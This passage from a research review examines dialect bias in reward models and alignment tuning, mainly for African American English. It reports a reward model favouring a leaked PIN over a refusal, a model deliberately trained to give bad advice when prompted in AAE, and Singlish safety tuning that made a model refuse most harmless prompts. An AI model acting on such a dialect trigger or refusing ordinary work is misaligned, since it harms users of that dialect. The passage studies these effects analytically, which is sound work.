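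They then translated the prompts and answers into AAE with ten rules that change grammar, such as dropping *is*, and ten that change spelling to reflect pronunciation, such as turning *the* into *deh*. AAE speakers had checked both sets of rules in earlier work. Three speakers found each grammar rule acceptable in at least 91% of cases. Linguistics students who speak AAE rated posts translated with the pronunciation rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but 3.01 for naturalness.

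The low score for naturalness is a serious limitation. The published examples include "pussen" for "person", "infermation" for "information" and "manned" for "manage", and a reader with no prejudice against AAE might still mark down such an answer for bad spelling. Mire and colleagues also used a classifier to estimate, from 0 to 1, how closely each text resembles AAE on Twitter. The chosen answers scored 0.06 before translation and 0.10 after, while human-written AAE texts scored 0.39. Part of that gap comes from genre, since most of the human-written texts were tweets, and even their standard English versions scored 0.19.

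### Accuracy, and what else could lower it

All 17 models ranked the answers less accurately in AAE than in standard English, where they were right 70% to 89% of the time. Accuracy fell by 1 to 7 percentage points, with an average of 4, and the fall was statistically significant in 12 models.

In one of the failures, the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" The chosen answer declined to give private information, and the rejected answer was "1234". The reward model scored the refusal higher after the standard English prompt, but scored "1234" higher after the AAE version, "What my partner iPhone PIN?" A language model trained on those AAE scores would learn to give out a PIN, or at least to invent one.

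However, the translation rules left "1234" unchanged and turned only the refusal into AAE, with phrases such as "deh owner of deh device", so the reward model scored a translated answer against an untranslated one. A penalty for the form of the refusal could have reversed the ranking even if the model processed the question correctly. A question about where to have a sick dog put down has the same imbalance. The rejected answer, "Sorry, but I can't assist with that", is identical in both versions, while the longer chosen answer has many altered words. These examples are selected failures, so they don't show how often the imbalance explains an error. Researchers could check this by repeating the test on items where the rules changed a similar share of the words in both answers.

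In another failure, the translation made the correct answer hard to read. "The result of 45 divided by 9 is 5" became "Deh result of 45 divided ba 9 5", and the reward model gave a higher score to the wrong answer, 22.5.

Reward models also lose accuracy after changes unrelated to dialect. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) altered RewardBench items in 28 ways, including paraphrases and typing errors. One model, internlm2-20b-reward, appears in both studies. Typing errors lowered its accuracy by 6 to 10 points and paraphrases by 8, compared with 4 for translation into AAE. These figures are only roughly comparable, because the two studies used different selections of items and most of the typing-error tests altered 30% of words. The effects also varied widely between models. Similar errors lowered the accuracy of a reward model based on Google's Gemma by 11 to 19 points but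 slightly improved that of one based on Meta's Llama.

Mire and colleagues did not include a comparison with typing errors, so their 4-point fall could reflect a general fragility in reward models. Either cause would be equally bad for someone who writes in AAE, but the remedy may be different. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase. On a set of difficult conversations, this roughly halved the accuracy lost to all the alterations, from 16.6 points to 8.7, but it lowered accuracy on unaltered text by 4 points. They did not test the method on dialect.

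### Scores for the same answer in two varieties

Reward models use different scales, so a gap of half a point may be large for one and trivial for another. Mire and colleagues therefore report Cohen's d, which expresses an average difference in units of standard deviation, a measure of how widely values vary. For paired texts, the usual version is

d = average difference within pairs / standard deviation of those differences

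If the standard version scores 0.5 points higher on average and the differences have a standard deviation of 1 point, d is 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. If the differences follow a bell curve, a d of 0.5 means the standard version scores higher in about 69% of pairs.

On the translated benchmark, all 17 models scored the standard English answers higher, with d between 0.44 and 1.03. On the same assumptions, the standard English answer would score higher in about 67% of pairs for the least affected model and 85% for the most affected.

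Mire and colleagues also tested whether reward models score AAE replies more favorably when the prompt is in AAE. The prompt's dialect made very little difference. After an AAE prompt, every model scored the standard English reply higher than the AAE one, with d between 0.34 and 0.85. After a standard English prompt, d ranged from 0.39 to 0.96, and no model's d differed by more than 0.11 between the two conditions. Training a language model on these scores would therefore push it to answer AAE prompts in standard English.

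*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports a similar tendency without any reward model. After a passage in AAE, all six language models assigned a higher probability to a standard English continuation than to an AAE one. Results were less uniform when the models had to choose between two continuations: Phi-4 picked standard English 60% of the time, while Gemma 3 picked AAE 63% of the time. A reward model could inherit this tendency from its base model, but Phi-4 and some of the others had already been aligned, so these results do not show that the tendency comes from pre-training.

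Reward models gave different results when people had written the AAE. Mire and colleagues combined two collections with 2,365 pairs of texts, mostly tweets in AAE that people had translated into standard English. Six models scored the standard versions higher, nine scored the AAE versions higher, and two showed no significant difference. d ranged from +0.34 to −0.65, where negative values mean higher scores for AAE.

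The researchers also checked whether a text's score correlated with how closely it resembled AAE, according to the classifier. Among the human-written texts, those closer to AAE scored lower in nine models and higher in eight. This is weaker evidence than the paired comparison because the texts also differ in content.

Mire and colleagues give more weight to the benchmark because tweets are unlike a chatbot's answers and the tweet collections had no prompts. The reward models had to score each tweet as a reply to an empty prompt, with unknown effects on the scores. This objection is reasonable, but the benchmark has its own weakness. Its AAE texts are machine translations of standard English originals, whereas the tweets were written in AAE and then translated into standard English. A reward model that gives lower scores to awkward, altered text would score standard English higher in the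 benchmark and could score AAE higher in the tweets. The claim that reward models generally score AAE lower therefore depends on artificial examples. A proper test, as the researchers suggest, would require AAE speakers to write pairs of prompts and answers in the format of preference data.

### How much AAE the preference data contains

One possible reason for the lower accuracy is that the reward models' training data contained little AAE. Mire and colleagues identified public preference data for 13 of the 17 models, sampled up to 30,000 examples from each dataset, and applied the same classifier. The average scores were between 0.05 and 0.08, about the same as for RewardBench answers before translation. These scores measure resemblance to AAE, not the percentage of texts written in it. The classifier was trained on tweets and may misjudge longer, more formal writing, but the scores are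 still far below those of the human-written AAE.

This supports the claim that AAE is rare in preference data, but it does not show that the rarity lowers accuracy. All 13 models had similarly little AAE in their data, so there is no model with much more AAE for comparison. Within this narrow range, there is no obvious link between the amount of AAE and the loss of accuracy. The model with the highest average, 0.08, lost only 1 point of accuracy on AAE, while another with 0.07 lost 7 points. The finding also covers only the texts, so it does not show who judged them.

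### Changing only the question

In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle (2026) reports a different experiment on ten reward models, using 1,200 reasoning questions, each written in both standard English and AAE. Elle attached the same correct answer to both versions of a question and compared the scores, so only the variety of English in the question changed. The wider study also covers tokenisers, training gradients and models' internal states.

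Eight of the ten models showed a statistically significant difference. Five gave the answer a higher score after the standard English question, and three after the AAE question. The direction also depended on the task:

| Task | Average score after a standard question minus score after an AAE question |
|---|---|
| Algorithms | +0.43 |
| Mathematics | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Logic | −0.08 |
| Planning | −0.14 |

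Within each task, d never exceeded 0.25 in either direction. These figures pool all ten models, so opposite tendencies partly cancel out. For paired differences, d equals the t statistic divided by the square root of the number of pairs. Calculated this way from the published results for single models, d is about 0.42 for the most affected model. That is close to the smallest effect that Mire and colleagues found when they compared translated answers.

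The two studies look contradictory, but they vary different parts of the conversation:

| | Mire and colleagues, reply test | Elle |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The variety of the answer | The variety of the question |
| What stays the same | The prompt | The answer |
| Source of the AAE | Translation rules | An existing set of paired questions |
| Models scoring standard English higher | 17 of 17 | 5 of 10 |
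| Models scoring AAE higher | None | 3 of 10 |

The difference matters because Bradley-Terry training depends only on the gap between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. If a reward model adds 3 points to every answer that follows an AAE question, the extra points cancel out in each comparison, so they don't affect which answer wins and training on preference data does not correct them. Elle scored only the correct answer to each question, so the experiment cannot distinguish such a shift from a change in how the model judges that answer. The inconsistent directions may therefore arise because training does not constrain how scores compare across prompts. By contrast, a higher score for standard English answers directly changes what a language model learns to write.

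Shifts in score between prompts matter when a developer uses a fixed cut-off, for example to discard every answer that scores below zero. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) found large shifts between languages, using RewardBench items and professional translations into 22 other languages. The four reward models tested usually ranked the answers correctly in every language, often more than 90% of the time, but they gave the same content the lowest scores in English and higher scores in languages with less online text, such as Hindi and Hebrew. Under a single cut-off, the share of answers that passed differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages. For example, the worse answer to the prompt "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?", which accepted the premise, scored −4.51 in English, below the cut-off, and +3.57 in Ukrainian, above it.

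These results also count against the idea that reward models simply give low scores to unfamiliar language, but the evidence is divided. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which language models, prompted to act as judges, gave lower scores to texts in low-resource languages. A reward model may treat Hindi as a different language but AAE as faulty English. To find out, researchers would need to test the same reward models on both dialects and other languages.

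Elle also scored single words and word fragments as answers to the question "What, in one word or subword, is the greatest thing ever?" Some, such as "wanna" and "lil", occurred only in the dialect texts, and others, such as "Calculate" and "regardless", only in the standard English ones. The dialect-only items scored higher on average across five dialects, with a d of 0.27, and nine of the ten models scored the AAE items higher. Elle concludes that the models do not penalise dialect words as such, and that the effect of dialect depends on context. But the two sets of words also differ in meaning, and "Calculate" is a poor answer to that question in any variety, so the result is weak evidence that reward models favour AAE.

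Both studies indicate that a reward model's score can depend on the variety of English a text is written in, even when the meaning stays the same. Neither supports a uniform penalty for AAE, because the direction of the effect varied both for Elle's questions and for the tweets that Mire and colleagues tested. The preference for standard English answers is the most consistent result, but the evidence for it comes entirely from rule-based translations. Elle's experiment does not contradict this preference, because it kept the answers the same.

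### What reward models inherit from their base models

A reward model may favour some groups' opinions as well as some forms of language. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven reward models with 60 demographic groups on 493 questions from US opinion surveys. Each model scored the possible answers to a question, and Elle converted the scores into percentages and measured how closely they matched each group's answers. The closest match was with people from the American South with less formal education.

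This would be surprising if reward models had absorbed the opinions of highly educated annotators like those whom OpenAI and Anthropic surveyed, although those people did not necessarily work on these seven models. The method also has a weakness, because a reward model whose scores are all close together produces nearly equal percentages for every option and therefore resembles any group whose members are evenly divided. The study still helps separate opinions from linguistic form, because it compares survey answers rather than dialects. A reward model could match the opinions of many AAE speakers and still give low scores to answers written in AAE.

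A reward model's values may come from pretraining rather than from annotators. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built from either Llama or Gemma. They give a reward model a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and have it score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as the answer. In earlier work, members of the team had found that a Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and a Llama-based one to variants of "Freedom", even though the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

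The new study repeated the comparison with 54 versions of such questions, using lists of words that psychologists had already sorted by meaning. When the question asked for something good, Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", higher than Gemma-based models did, and ranked words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", lower. The differences were moderate (d between 0.40 and 0.43). Christian and colleagues found the same contrast in the probabilities that the pre-trained versions of Llama and Gemma assigned to these words, before any preference training.

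They then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using identical preference data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed early in training, then levelled off about a third of the way through and never closed. In further runs with different amounts of data, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to offset the difference. Reward models based on Qwen, a Chinese model family, still differed from the other two even with that much data. A large gap also remained between a pair of Llama and Gemma reward models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. That team's method is designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities, and it may preserve the base model's biases as well.

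Christian and colleagues did not test dialect, and their comparison can only detect differences between base models. If Llama and Gemma had both learned an equally strong preference for standard English in pre-training, the comparison would not show it. But the experiment does show that preference data may only partly overwrite what a base model has learned, so a low score for AAE need not come from annotators.

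Mire and colleagues published figures for individual models, which allow a rough comparison of the effects of the base model and the preference data. In the table below, a positive d means higher scores for standard English. The first two models have different base models but were trained on the same preference dataset, while the other four are all based on Llama 3 8B and were trained on different preference data.

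| Reward model | Base model | d on translated answers | d on human-written texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | Mistral 7B | +1.03 | +0.08 |
| Gemma-2B-rewardmodel-baseline | Gemma 2B | +0.58 | −0.17 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | Llama 3 8B | +0.68 | +0.25 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | Llama 3 8B | +0.71 | +0.05 |
| llama-3-tulu-2-8b-uf-mean-rm | Llama 3 8B | +0.93 | −0.03 (not significant) |
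| GRM-llama3-8B-distill | Llama 3 8B | +0.87 | −0.26 |

The Mistral-based and Gemma-based models were trained on the same preference data, but they lean towards opposite dialects on the human-written texts. The four Llama-based models also range from favouring standard English to favouring AAE. Neither the base model nor the preference data alone appears to determine the result. However, the models also differ in training method, and the first two differ in size, so this is not a controlled comparison.

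Five of the 17 models were trained with direct preference optimization (DPO). A DPO model's implicit score measures only change from the starting model, so any preference the starting model already had should cancel out. On the translated benchmark, these five still scored standard English answers higher, with d between 0.44 and 0.62, compared with an average of about 0.75 for the other 12. This suggests that preference tuning itself can strengthen a preference for standard English.

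On the human-written texts, however, four of the five scored AAE higher, and three of them had the largest differences in favour of AAE in the whole study. The benchmark result may also come from how the score is calculated. The score adds up changes over all the tokens in an answer, and unusual spellings such as "infermation" tend to break into more tokens. If tuning slightly lowered the probability of most tokens, the translated answers would score lower simply because they contained more tokens.

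## Training experiments: models compared before and after alignment

Researchers have come closest to testing the causal claim directly by changing one part of training at a time. Some compared models before and after alignment, others rewrote preference data in African American English (AAE), and others tuned models on ratings from different groups of people. None used judgements from annotators recruited because they speak a dialect, so part of the claim remains untested.

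### Accuracy in three national varieties of English

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, varied only the stage of training. Using nine published models of about 7 billion parameters from the Llama 2 and Mistral families, they compared pre-trained models with their versions after supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning. Developers have long since replaced these models, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

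The models read transcripts of a guessing game in which one player describes a secret word without using certain words. In one American transcript, the player describes Steve Jobs as the head of a company whose symbol is a bitten fruit. Each transcript stops just before the other player's correct guess, and the model has to supply the word. The players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English. Ryan and colleagues call these varieties dialects, although each is national and includes both formal and informal speech.

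Before alignment, Llama 2 guessed about 5% of the words and Mistral about 8%, with gaps of only about 1 percentage point between varieties. After alignment, the gap reached as much as 17.1 points. Accuracy in the Mistral-based models rose in every variety, but most in American English. Nearly all of the change came from supervised fine-tuning, which two developers had carried out on Mistral with different data:

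| Version after fine-tuning | American English | Nigerian English | Indian English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT | +29.3 points | +20.3 points | +15.2 points |
| OpenChat 3.5 | +36.3 points | +27.9 points | +20.3 points |

Preference tuning then turned Mistral SFT into the chatbot Zephyr and OpenChat into Starling. It significantly improved Zephyr's accuracy in American English but made no significant difference to Starling in any variety. The stage at which annotators compare answers therefore added little to the gap. GPT-4 made those comparisons for three of the four finished chatbots, and humans made them only for Llama 2 Chat. Much of the fine-tuning data was also machine-written, so the study is poor evidence about human annotators.

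It's also unclear whether fine-tuning created the gap or revealed it. A model that guesses 8% of the words correctly cannot show a 17-point gap, however badly it understands Nigerian English. Fine-tuning teaches a model to answer in the requested form, and differences in comprehension left over from pre-training may then start to show. An additional test of Alibaba's Qwen shows how much the form of the answer matters. The aligned version at first did worse than the pre-trained one because it explained its guesses and hit the ten-token limit. With a limit of 100 tokens and its usual chat format, it improved, and did best in American English.

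The American, Indian and Nigerian players also had different conversations, so some groups' clues may have been harder. American English does not always gain the most from fine-tuning. Yi, a model from another Chinese company, gained 7.4 points in Indian English, 4.0 in American and 2.4 in Nigerian.

### Other languages and other countries' opinions

Ryan and colleagues also tested the models in nine languages, including Arabic, Bengali and Swahili. Alignment mostly helped, even though the developers intended to build English chatbots. On a multiple-choice reading test, accuracy improved in most languages and never fell significantly.

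A second test, in which the model had to copy the answer to a question out of a passage, gave mixed results that roughly matched the languages in the fine-tuning data. The data for Tülu, a chatbot based on Llama 2, was 13.1% non-English, mainly because it included conversations shared by ChatGPT users around the world. Tülu improved in six of the nine languages. Zephyr's fine-tuning data was 99.9% English, and Zephyr got significantly worse in six of the nine. All four chatbots lost accuracy in Bengali; Tülu's data contained 71 Bengali examples and Zephyr's contained none. Tülu and Zephyr differ in their base models and in much else, so this is a correlation, but it suggests that a modest amount of data in other languages can help. Accuracy in English improved as well, so the gains in other languages did not come at its expense.

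For opinions, the researchers used 245 survey questions that people in seven countries had answered. One was whether drinking alcohol is morally acceptable. In Jordan 86% of people called it unacceptable, compared with 16% in the United States. The researchers compared each country's answers with a model's probabilities for the options, using a similarity score that is 100% when the two match exactly.

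Alignment moved the models closer to American opinion relative to opinion in Jordan, China and Nigeria. Llama 2 was 0.3 points closer to American answers than to Jordanian ones, and Llama 2 Chat was 4.5 points closer. For China, the gap grew from 1.4 to 3.1 points. Llama 2 was 2.5 points closer to Nigerian answers than to American ones, but Llama 2 Chat was 3.5 points closer to the American ones. The other chatbots showed similar trends, but the models' agreement with Germany and Australia did not change significantly relative to their agreement with the United States.

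Llama 2 Chat had learned from people and the other three from GPT-4, so the shift does not depend on human annotators. It does not simply follow the developers' nationality either, because neither Qwen nor Yi moved towards Chinese opinion. The shift may occur because alignment data from very different sources contains similar English-language material, but the study cannot test this because it did not vary the data.

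### A bias that stayed in the reward model

Reward models score some AAE answers lower than the same answers in standard English, but a chatbot tuned with such a model may not learn the same preference. Ryan and colleagues found a case in which a chatbot did not learn the bias of the reward model used to tune it.

They collected 554 questions from Reddit, such as "Which country has the best flag?", and had Starling's reward model score 181 countries as the answer to each. Overall, the model ranked the United States second, behind Morocco, and many countries in central Africa and the Middle East near the bottom. For the roughly 20 countries that Gallup had asked Americans to rate, the model's ranking closely matched the Americans' ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.93 for the 2017 poll and 0.85 for the 2023 poll (1 would be an identical order).

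The Starling chatbot's ranking of countries stayed close to that of Mistral, its base model, and correlated poorly with the reward model's. Ryan and colleagues think that questions about countries rarely came up in preference tuning, so the reward model's scores for them never influenced the chatbot. Part of the mismatch could also come from how the researchers measured the chatbot's ranking. They ranked countries by how predictable each answer was to the chatbot, which may depend on how often a country's name appears in its training data.

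If their explanation is right, the reward model's penalty on AAE would rarely apply during reinforcement learning. The reward model scores answers that the language model itself has written, and a chatbot that already answers nearly everything in standard English writes few answers in AAE. The penalty could still keep the chatbot from ever learning to answer in AAE. Christian and colleagues' finding that reward models inherit values from their base models also fits this explanation, since in both cases pre-training had effects that preference data did not remove.

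### Preference data rewritten in African American English

One remedy for the shortage of AAE in preference data is to translate existing data into it. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, did this with the comparisons that Anthropic had collected for its early models. They used GPT-3.5 to translate 74,806 of them into AAE and kept the original annotators' choices. They then applied direct preference optimization (DPO) to Llama 3 8B with the original data, with the translations, and with an even mix of the two.

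To look for covert prejudice, the researchers borrowed a method that gives a model paired texts in AAE and standard English and measures which personality traits and jobs it associates with each writer, without mentioning race. For each trait they took the logarithm of its probability after the AAE text divided by its probability after the standard English text, and averaged this over the pairs. A positive score means that the model links the trait more with AAE. The table shows how far the average score moved during preference tuning:

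| Base model and preference data | Change for traits | Change for jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, original data | +0.175 | −0.022 |
| Llama 3, half AAE | +0.106 | +0.139 |
| Llama 3, all AAE | +0.157 | +0.194 |
| Llama 3 with supervised fine-tuning first, original data | +0.053 | +0.077 |
| Mistral, original data | +0.044 | +0.097 |

A change of +0.175 means that the typical trait became about 19% more likely after AAE text, relative to standard English. The average includes insults as well as compliments, so this increase is not in itself an improvement. Before tuning, Llama 3 linked both very favourable and very unfavourable traits with AAE and neutral ones with standard English. This pattern stayed broadly the same under three preference-tuning methods and three preference datasets, and after three passes through the data instead of one. Translating the data into AAE did not remove it.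 Barnhart and colleagues conclude that the associations come from pre-training and that preference tuning barely changes them.

The more AAE the data contained, the more the model associated jobs in general with AAE, which suggests that the language of the data had some effect. However, each figure for jobs comes from a single trained model, and the average again mixes prestigious jobs with menial ones. When the AAE and standard English texts differed in meaning, almost every model in the study still linked less prestigious jobs with AAE.

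Translated data might do so little because both answers in each pair are in AAE, so the data records no preference between AAE and standard English. Anthropic's annotators also compared answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and few of those comparisons are likely to have involved judging a person's character by their dialect. The experiment shows that translating existing preference data is a weak remedy for covert prejudice. It does not show what would happen if AAE speakers made the comparisons, or if the data included answers that misjudged a dialect speaker and were marked as worse.

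The same preference tuning moved Llama 3's trait associations by only 0.053, instead of 0.175, when the researchers first fine-tuned the model on 100,000 example answers. They say that supervised fine-tuning "calcifies" the model's biases. This result rests on one fine-tuning dataset, but the smaller shift is the realistic case because developers nearly always fine-tune before preference tuning.

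The researchers trained their own models fairly lightly, using LoRA, a low-compute method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. Meta's official chat version of Llama 3, which had far more extensive training, showed a flatter pattern, perhaps the closest to neutral of all the models. But it still linked the vast majority of traits, good and bad, with standard English. Heavy alignment can apparently change these associations, though nobody outside Meta can tell which part of the training changed them.

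### Ratings from different groups of people

Ali, Zhao and colleagues varied the annotators in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, a paper for the 2026 AAAI conference. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person rated five answers on five qualities, including toxicity, helpfulness and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. The 1,761 prompts and answers all concerned gender. The answers came from a model without safety training so that some would be offensive. The German participants read machine translations that a native speaker had checked.

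Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants 44% more than white participants. These percentages come from a statistical model of ordered ratings, so they probably describe differences in the odds of a higher rating, not in the rating itself. People within each group also disagreed a great deal. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, agreement about toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44 in every group.

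The researchers then used DPO to tune seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on equal amounts of data from each group. They also tried different rating scales, ways of handling disagreement and training methods. GPT-4o-mini scored the tuned models' answers. The differences below are averages over the seven models, and 0.05 corresponds to 5 percentage points:

| Comparison | Quality measured | Difference |
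|---|---|---|
| Liberal raters minus conservative raters | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White raters minus Black raters | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Female raters minus male raters | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Five-point scale minus two-point scale | Toxicity | −0.044 |
| All ratings kept minus majority vote | Toxicity | −0.084 |
| DPO minus GRPO, another training method | Toxicity | −0.139 |

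These comparisons are the clearest evidence that who supplies the ratings can change a model's behaviour, because the models in each comparison differed only in whose ratings they learned from. The effects are small but statistically significant. They are also narrow. For example, tuning on women's toxicity ratings had no detectable effect on emotional awareness.

Ali and colleagues emphasise that technical choices mattered more than the raters' identity. That is true of the training method and the handling of disagreement, but the choice of scale had about the same effect as the choice of rater group. The ways of handling disagreement also kept different amounts of data, which complicates the comparison. Raters disagreed on 85% of the answers, so keeping only unanimous cases discarded most of the data. That version reduced toxicity by only 0.039, compared with 0.242 when the researchers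 kept every rating. Averaging the ratings for each answer reduced it by 0.229, almost as much, so the amount of data does not explain everything. The comparison matters for linguistic minorities because majority voting is the step most likely to erase their judgements.

Models trained on Black participants' ratings scored lower on emotional awareness than those trained on white participants' ratings, but GPT-4o-mini assigned those scores. It agreed with human experts 85% of the time, which is little evidence of whether Black users would agree with it. The Black participants might have judged the models trained on their ratings to be better.

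The study did not address dialect, and the answers were in ordinary English or German. The experiment supports half of the causal claim, that annotators' backgrounds can have a detectable effect on a tuned model. It doesn't show whether dialect speakers would have a different effect from other people, or whether that difference would change how a model responds to dialect.

### Safety tuning in Singlish

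Developers can also try to fix a model's weakness in a particular language variety by collecting alignment data in that variety. Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Safe at the Margins* with Singlish, an English-based creole of Singapore that draws on Malay, Tamil and several kinds of Chinese. They started with SEA-Lion, a version of Llama 3 8B for South-East Asian languages that had no explicit safety training.

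The researchers took harmless and abusive comments from a Singaporean forum and from Singapore-based sections of Reddit, and put them into prompts such as "Continue this conversation between two Singaporeans". For the abusive comments, the good answer was a refusal written by GPT-4o and the bad answer was SEA-Lion's own reply. For the harmless comments, SEA-Lion's own reply was the good answer and there was no bad one.

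This difference decided which methods could use which data. DPO needs pairs, so it could learn only from the abusive prompts. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) needs only single answers with a label of good or bad, so it could learn from the harmless prompts as well. Each model trained on 25,000 examples, and the researchers tested it on another 25,000 prompts, half of them harmless. Automatic classifiers counted harmful answers and refusals:

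| Training | Harmful answers to abusive prompts | Refusals of abusive prompts | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SEA-Lion) | 50.5% | 9.3% | 0.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9.8% | 98.5% | 1.2% |
| KTO | 5.5% | 76.5% | 3.4% |
| DPO | 7.4% | 92.7% | 69.4% |
| Fine-tuning, then KTO | 8.7% | 99.6% | 1.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 8.1% | 99.4% | 24.0% |

Supervised fine-tuning alone achieved most of the improvement. Lim and colleagues prefer fine-tuning followed by KTO, and they report in their summary that it reduced toxicity by 99%. However, the share of harmful answers fell from 50.5% to 8.7%, a reduction of 83%, and the figure close to 99% is the refusal rate. The true reduction may be larger than 83%. The model refused 99.6% of abusive prompts, so almost all of the answers classed as harmful must also count as refusals. Either the toxicity classifier flagged refusals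 that repeated an offensive word, or the model sometimes began by refusing and then complied.

After DPO, the model refused 69.4% of harmless Singlish prompts because every example it was trained on rewarded a refusal. The main problem was the training data, not DPO itself. When the researchers fine-tuned the model and then applied KTO using only abusive prompts, it refused 30.6% of the harmless ones, compared with 1.0% when KTO used both abusive and harmless prompts. A developer who collects only harmful examples in a dialect may therefore train the model to refuse prompts simply because they are in that dialect.

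The low rate of false refusals may make the method look better than it is. The researchers used 21 prompt templates but removed 10 from the harmless set because those 10 often drew harmful replies from SEA-Lion even with harmless comments. A model could then learn to refuse whenever it saw one of these 10 templates, whatever the comment said. If the test prompts followed the same pattern, this shortcut would have raised the scores, and ordinary Singlish users, who do not write in templates, would benefit less.

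The repair, which combined fine-tuning and KTO, modestly lowered the score on a test of following precise instructions, from 78.7 to 71.5. Scores for knowledge, reasoning and mathematics barely changed or rose slightly. KTO without fine-tuning did not lower the instruction score, but the resulting model refused fewer abusive prompts.

Lim and colleagues did not train a comparison model on the same amount of safety data in standard English, so the experiment cannot show that the Singlish in the data made the difference. Safety training may even carry over between varieties. On ToxiGen, a set of machine-written English statements about minority groups, harmful answers fell from 19.5% to 5.9%, although the safety data was in Singlish.

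### How the cost of safety tuning differs by language

Safety tuning can also make answers to harmless requests less useful. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, August 2026) tests whether this effect is equally large in every language. The researchers copied four open models and removed each copy's safety behaviour by editing its weights to delete the internal signal that triggers refusals. Both versions answered harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a Python process, in English and in GPT-4o's translations into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. GPT-5-mini judged which answer was more helpful. The researchers define the safety cost in a language as how often the edited copy wins, counting a tie as half a win.

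| Model | Safety cost in English | Average in the five other languages | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 18% | 37% | +19.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 28% | 39% | +10.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50% | 51% | +0.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 57% | 47% | −10.3 |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that speakers of other languages consistently lose more from safety tuning than English speakers do, but this is true of only two of the four models. "Cost" is also a misleading word for some of these numbers, because a figure below 50% means that the judge usually preferred the safety-tuned version. Gemma's safety tuning therefore did not make its answers worse in any of these languages. Its advantage over the edited copy was larger for English speakers than for everyone else, though part of that advantage may reflect damage from the editing.

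On ordinary requests that do not sound dangerous, Gemma's gap between English and the other languages shrank from 19.3 points to 6.2, and Qwen2.5's gap disappeared. The difference therefore seems to arise mostly on requests that a model is close to refusing. When the researchers compared only answers of similar length, the gap fell to 13.3 points for Gemma and 8.0 for Qwen2.5. Outright refusals explained most of the difference on the hardest prompts but little of it on the easier ones, where the safety-tuned models answered with fewer practical details.

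Editing a finished model is an indirect way to study training, so Yoon and colleagues also trained two models from the same pre-trained version of Qwen3 8B. Both learned from 60,000 instructions spread evenly over the six languages. One also received 20,000 more ordinary instructions in the same languages, while the other received 20,000 English safety examples. They mixed each model's data together instead of training in stages.

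This time, English safety data made the model less helpful mainly in English. The model without safety data won 57.9% of the comparisons in English, but only 41.6% on average in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai, where the judge preferred the safety-tuned version. The researchers left out Korean because the small models often wrote broken text in it. Yoon and colleagues present this result as confirmation of their main method, since the edited Qwen3 32B showed the same pattern.

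The experiment is also the most direct evidence here on the effect of English-only data, and it counts against the simplest version of the causal claim. When safety examples are all in English, the model can become less helpful to English speakers, while speakers of other languages may get less of both the caution and the protection. But the additional data was English for one model and multilingual for the other, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of safety examples from the effect of their language. Separating the two would require a third model trained on the same safety examples in all the languages. The researchers did not test dialects, but they mention AAE as a subject for later work.

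### Whether trained misbehaviour carries across dialects

An effect tied to the language of the training data might also occur between varieties of English. In a preliminary experiment, an independent researcher tested a version of Qwen2.5 14B that others had trained to give bad medical advice in response to standard English questions. This training also makes the model behave badly on other subjects. On most test prompts, it behaved better when the prompt was in AAE than in standard English. The original model had behaved the same way in both varieties.

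The researcher then trained the model on about 7,000 examples in which AAE questions received bad advice and standard English questions received good advice. The trained model behaved markedly worse towards AAE prompts, even on subjects other than medicine. The test used one model and a handful of prompts, and GPT models wrote the AAE. Some prompts also did not fit the pattern in the first part. Still, the second part shows that a model can learn to treat a dialect as a cue for how to behave. The researcher put this link in the training data on purpose, and it is unknown how strong an accidental link in ordinary alignment data would have to be to have the same effect.

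## How models judge dialect speakers and rewrite their words

The method that Barnhart and colleagues used to look for covert prejudice began as a test of human listeners. In a matched-guise test, people hear recordings in two languages or dialects and rate each speaker's traits, such as intelligence or trustworthiness. In the strictest form, one person makes both recordings, so a difference in the ratings cannot come from the speaker's identity. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, a study of housing judgements, Abdullah and Orji (2026) trace the method to work that Wallace Lambert and colleagues published in 1960. They also describe a version outside the laboratory, reported by Purnell, Idsardi and Baugh in 1999, in which one speaker phoned the same landlords in standard English, AAE and Chicano English. In mostly white areas, the calls in AAE and Chicano English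 led to substantially fewer appointments.

### From listeners to language models

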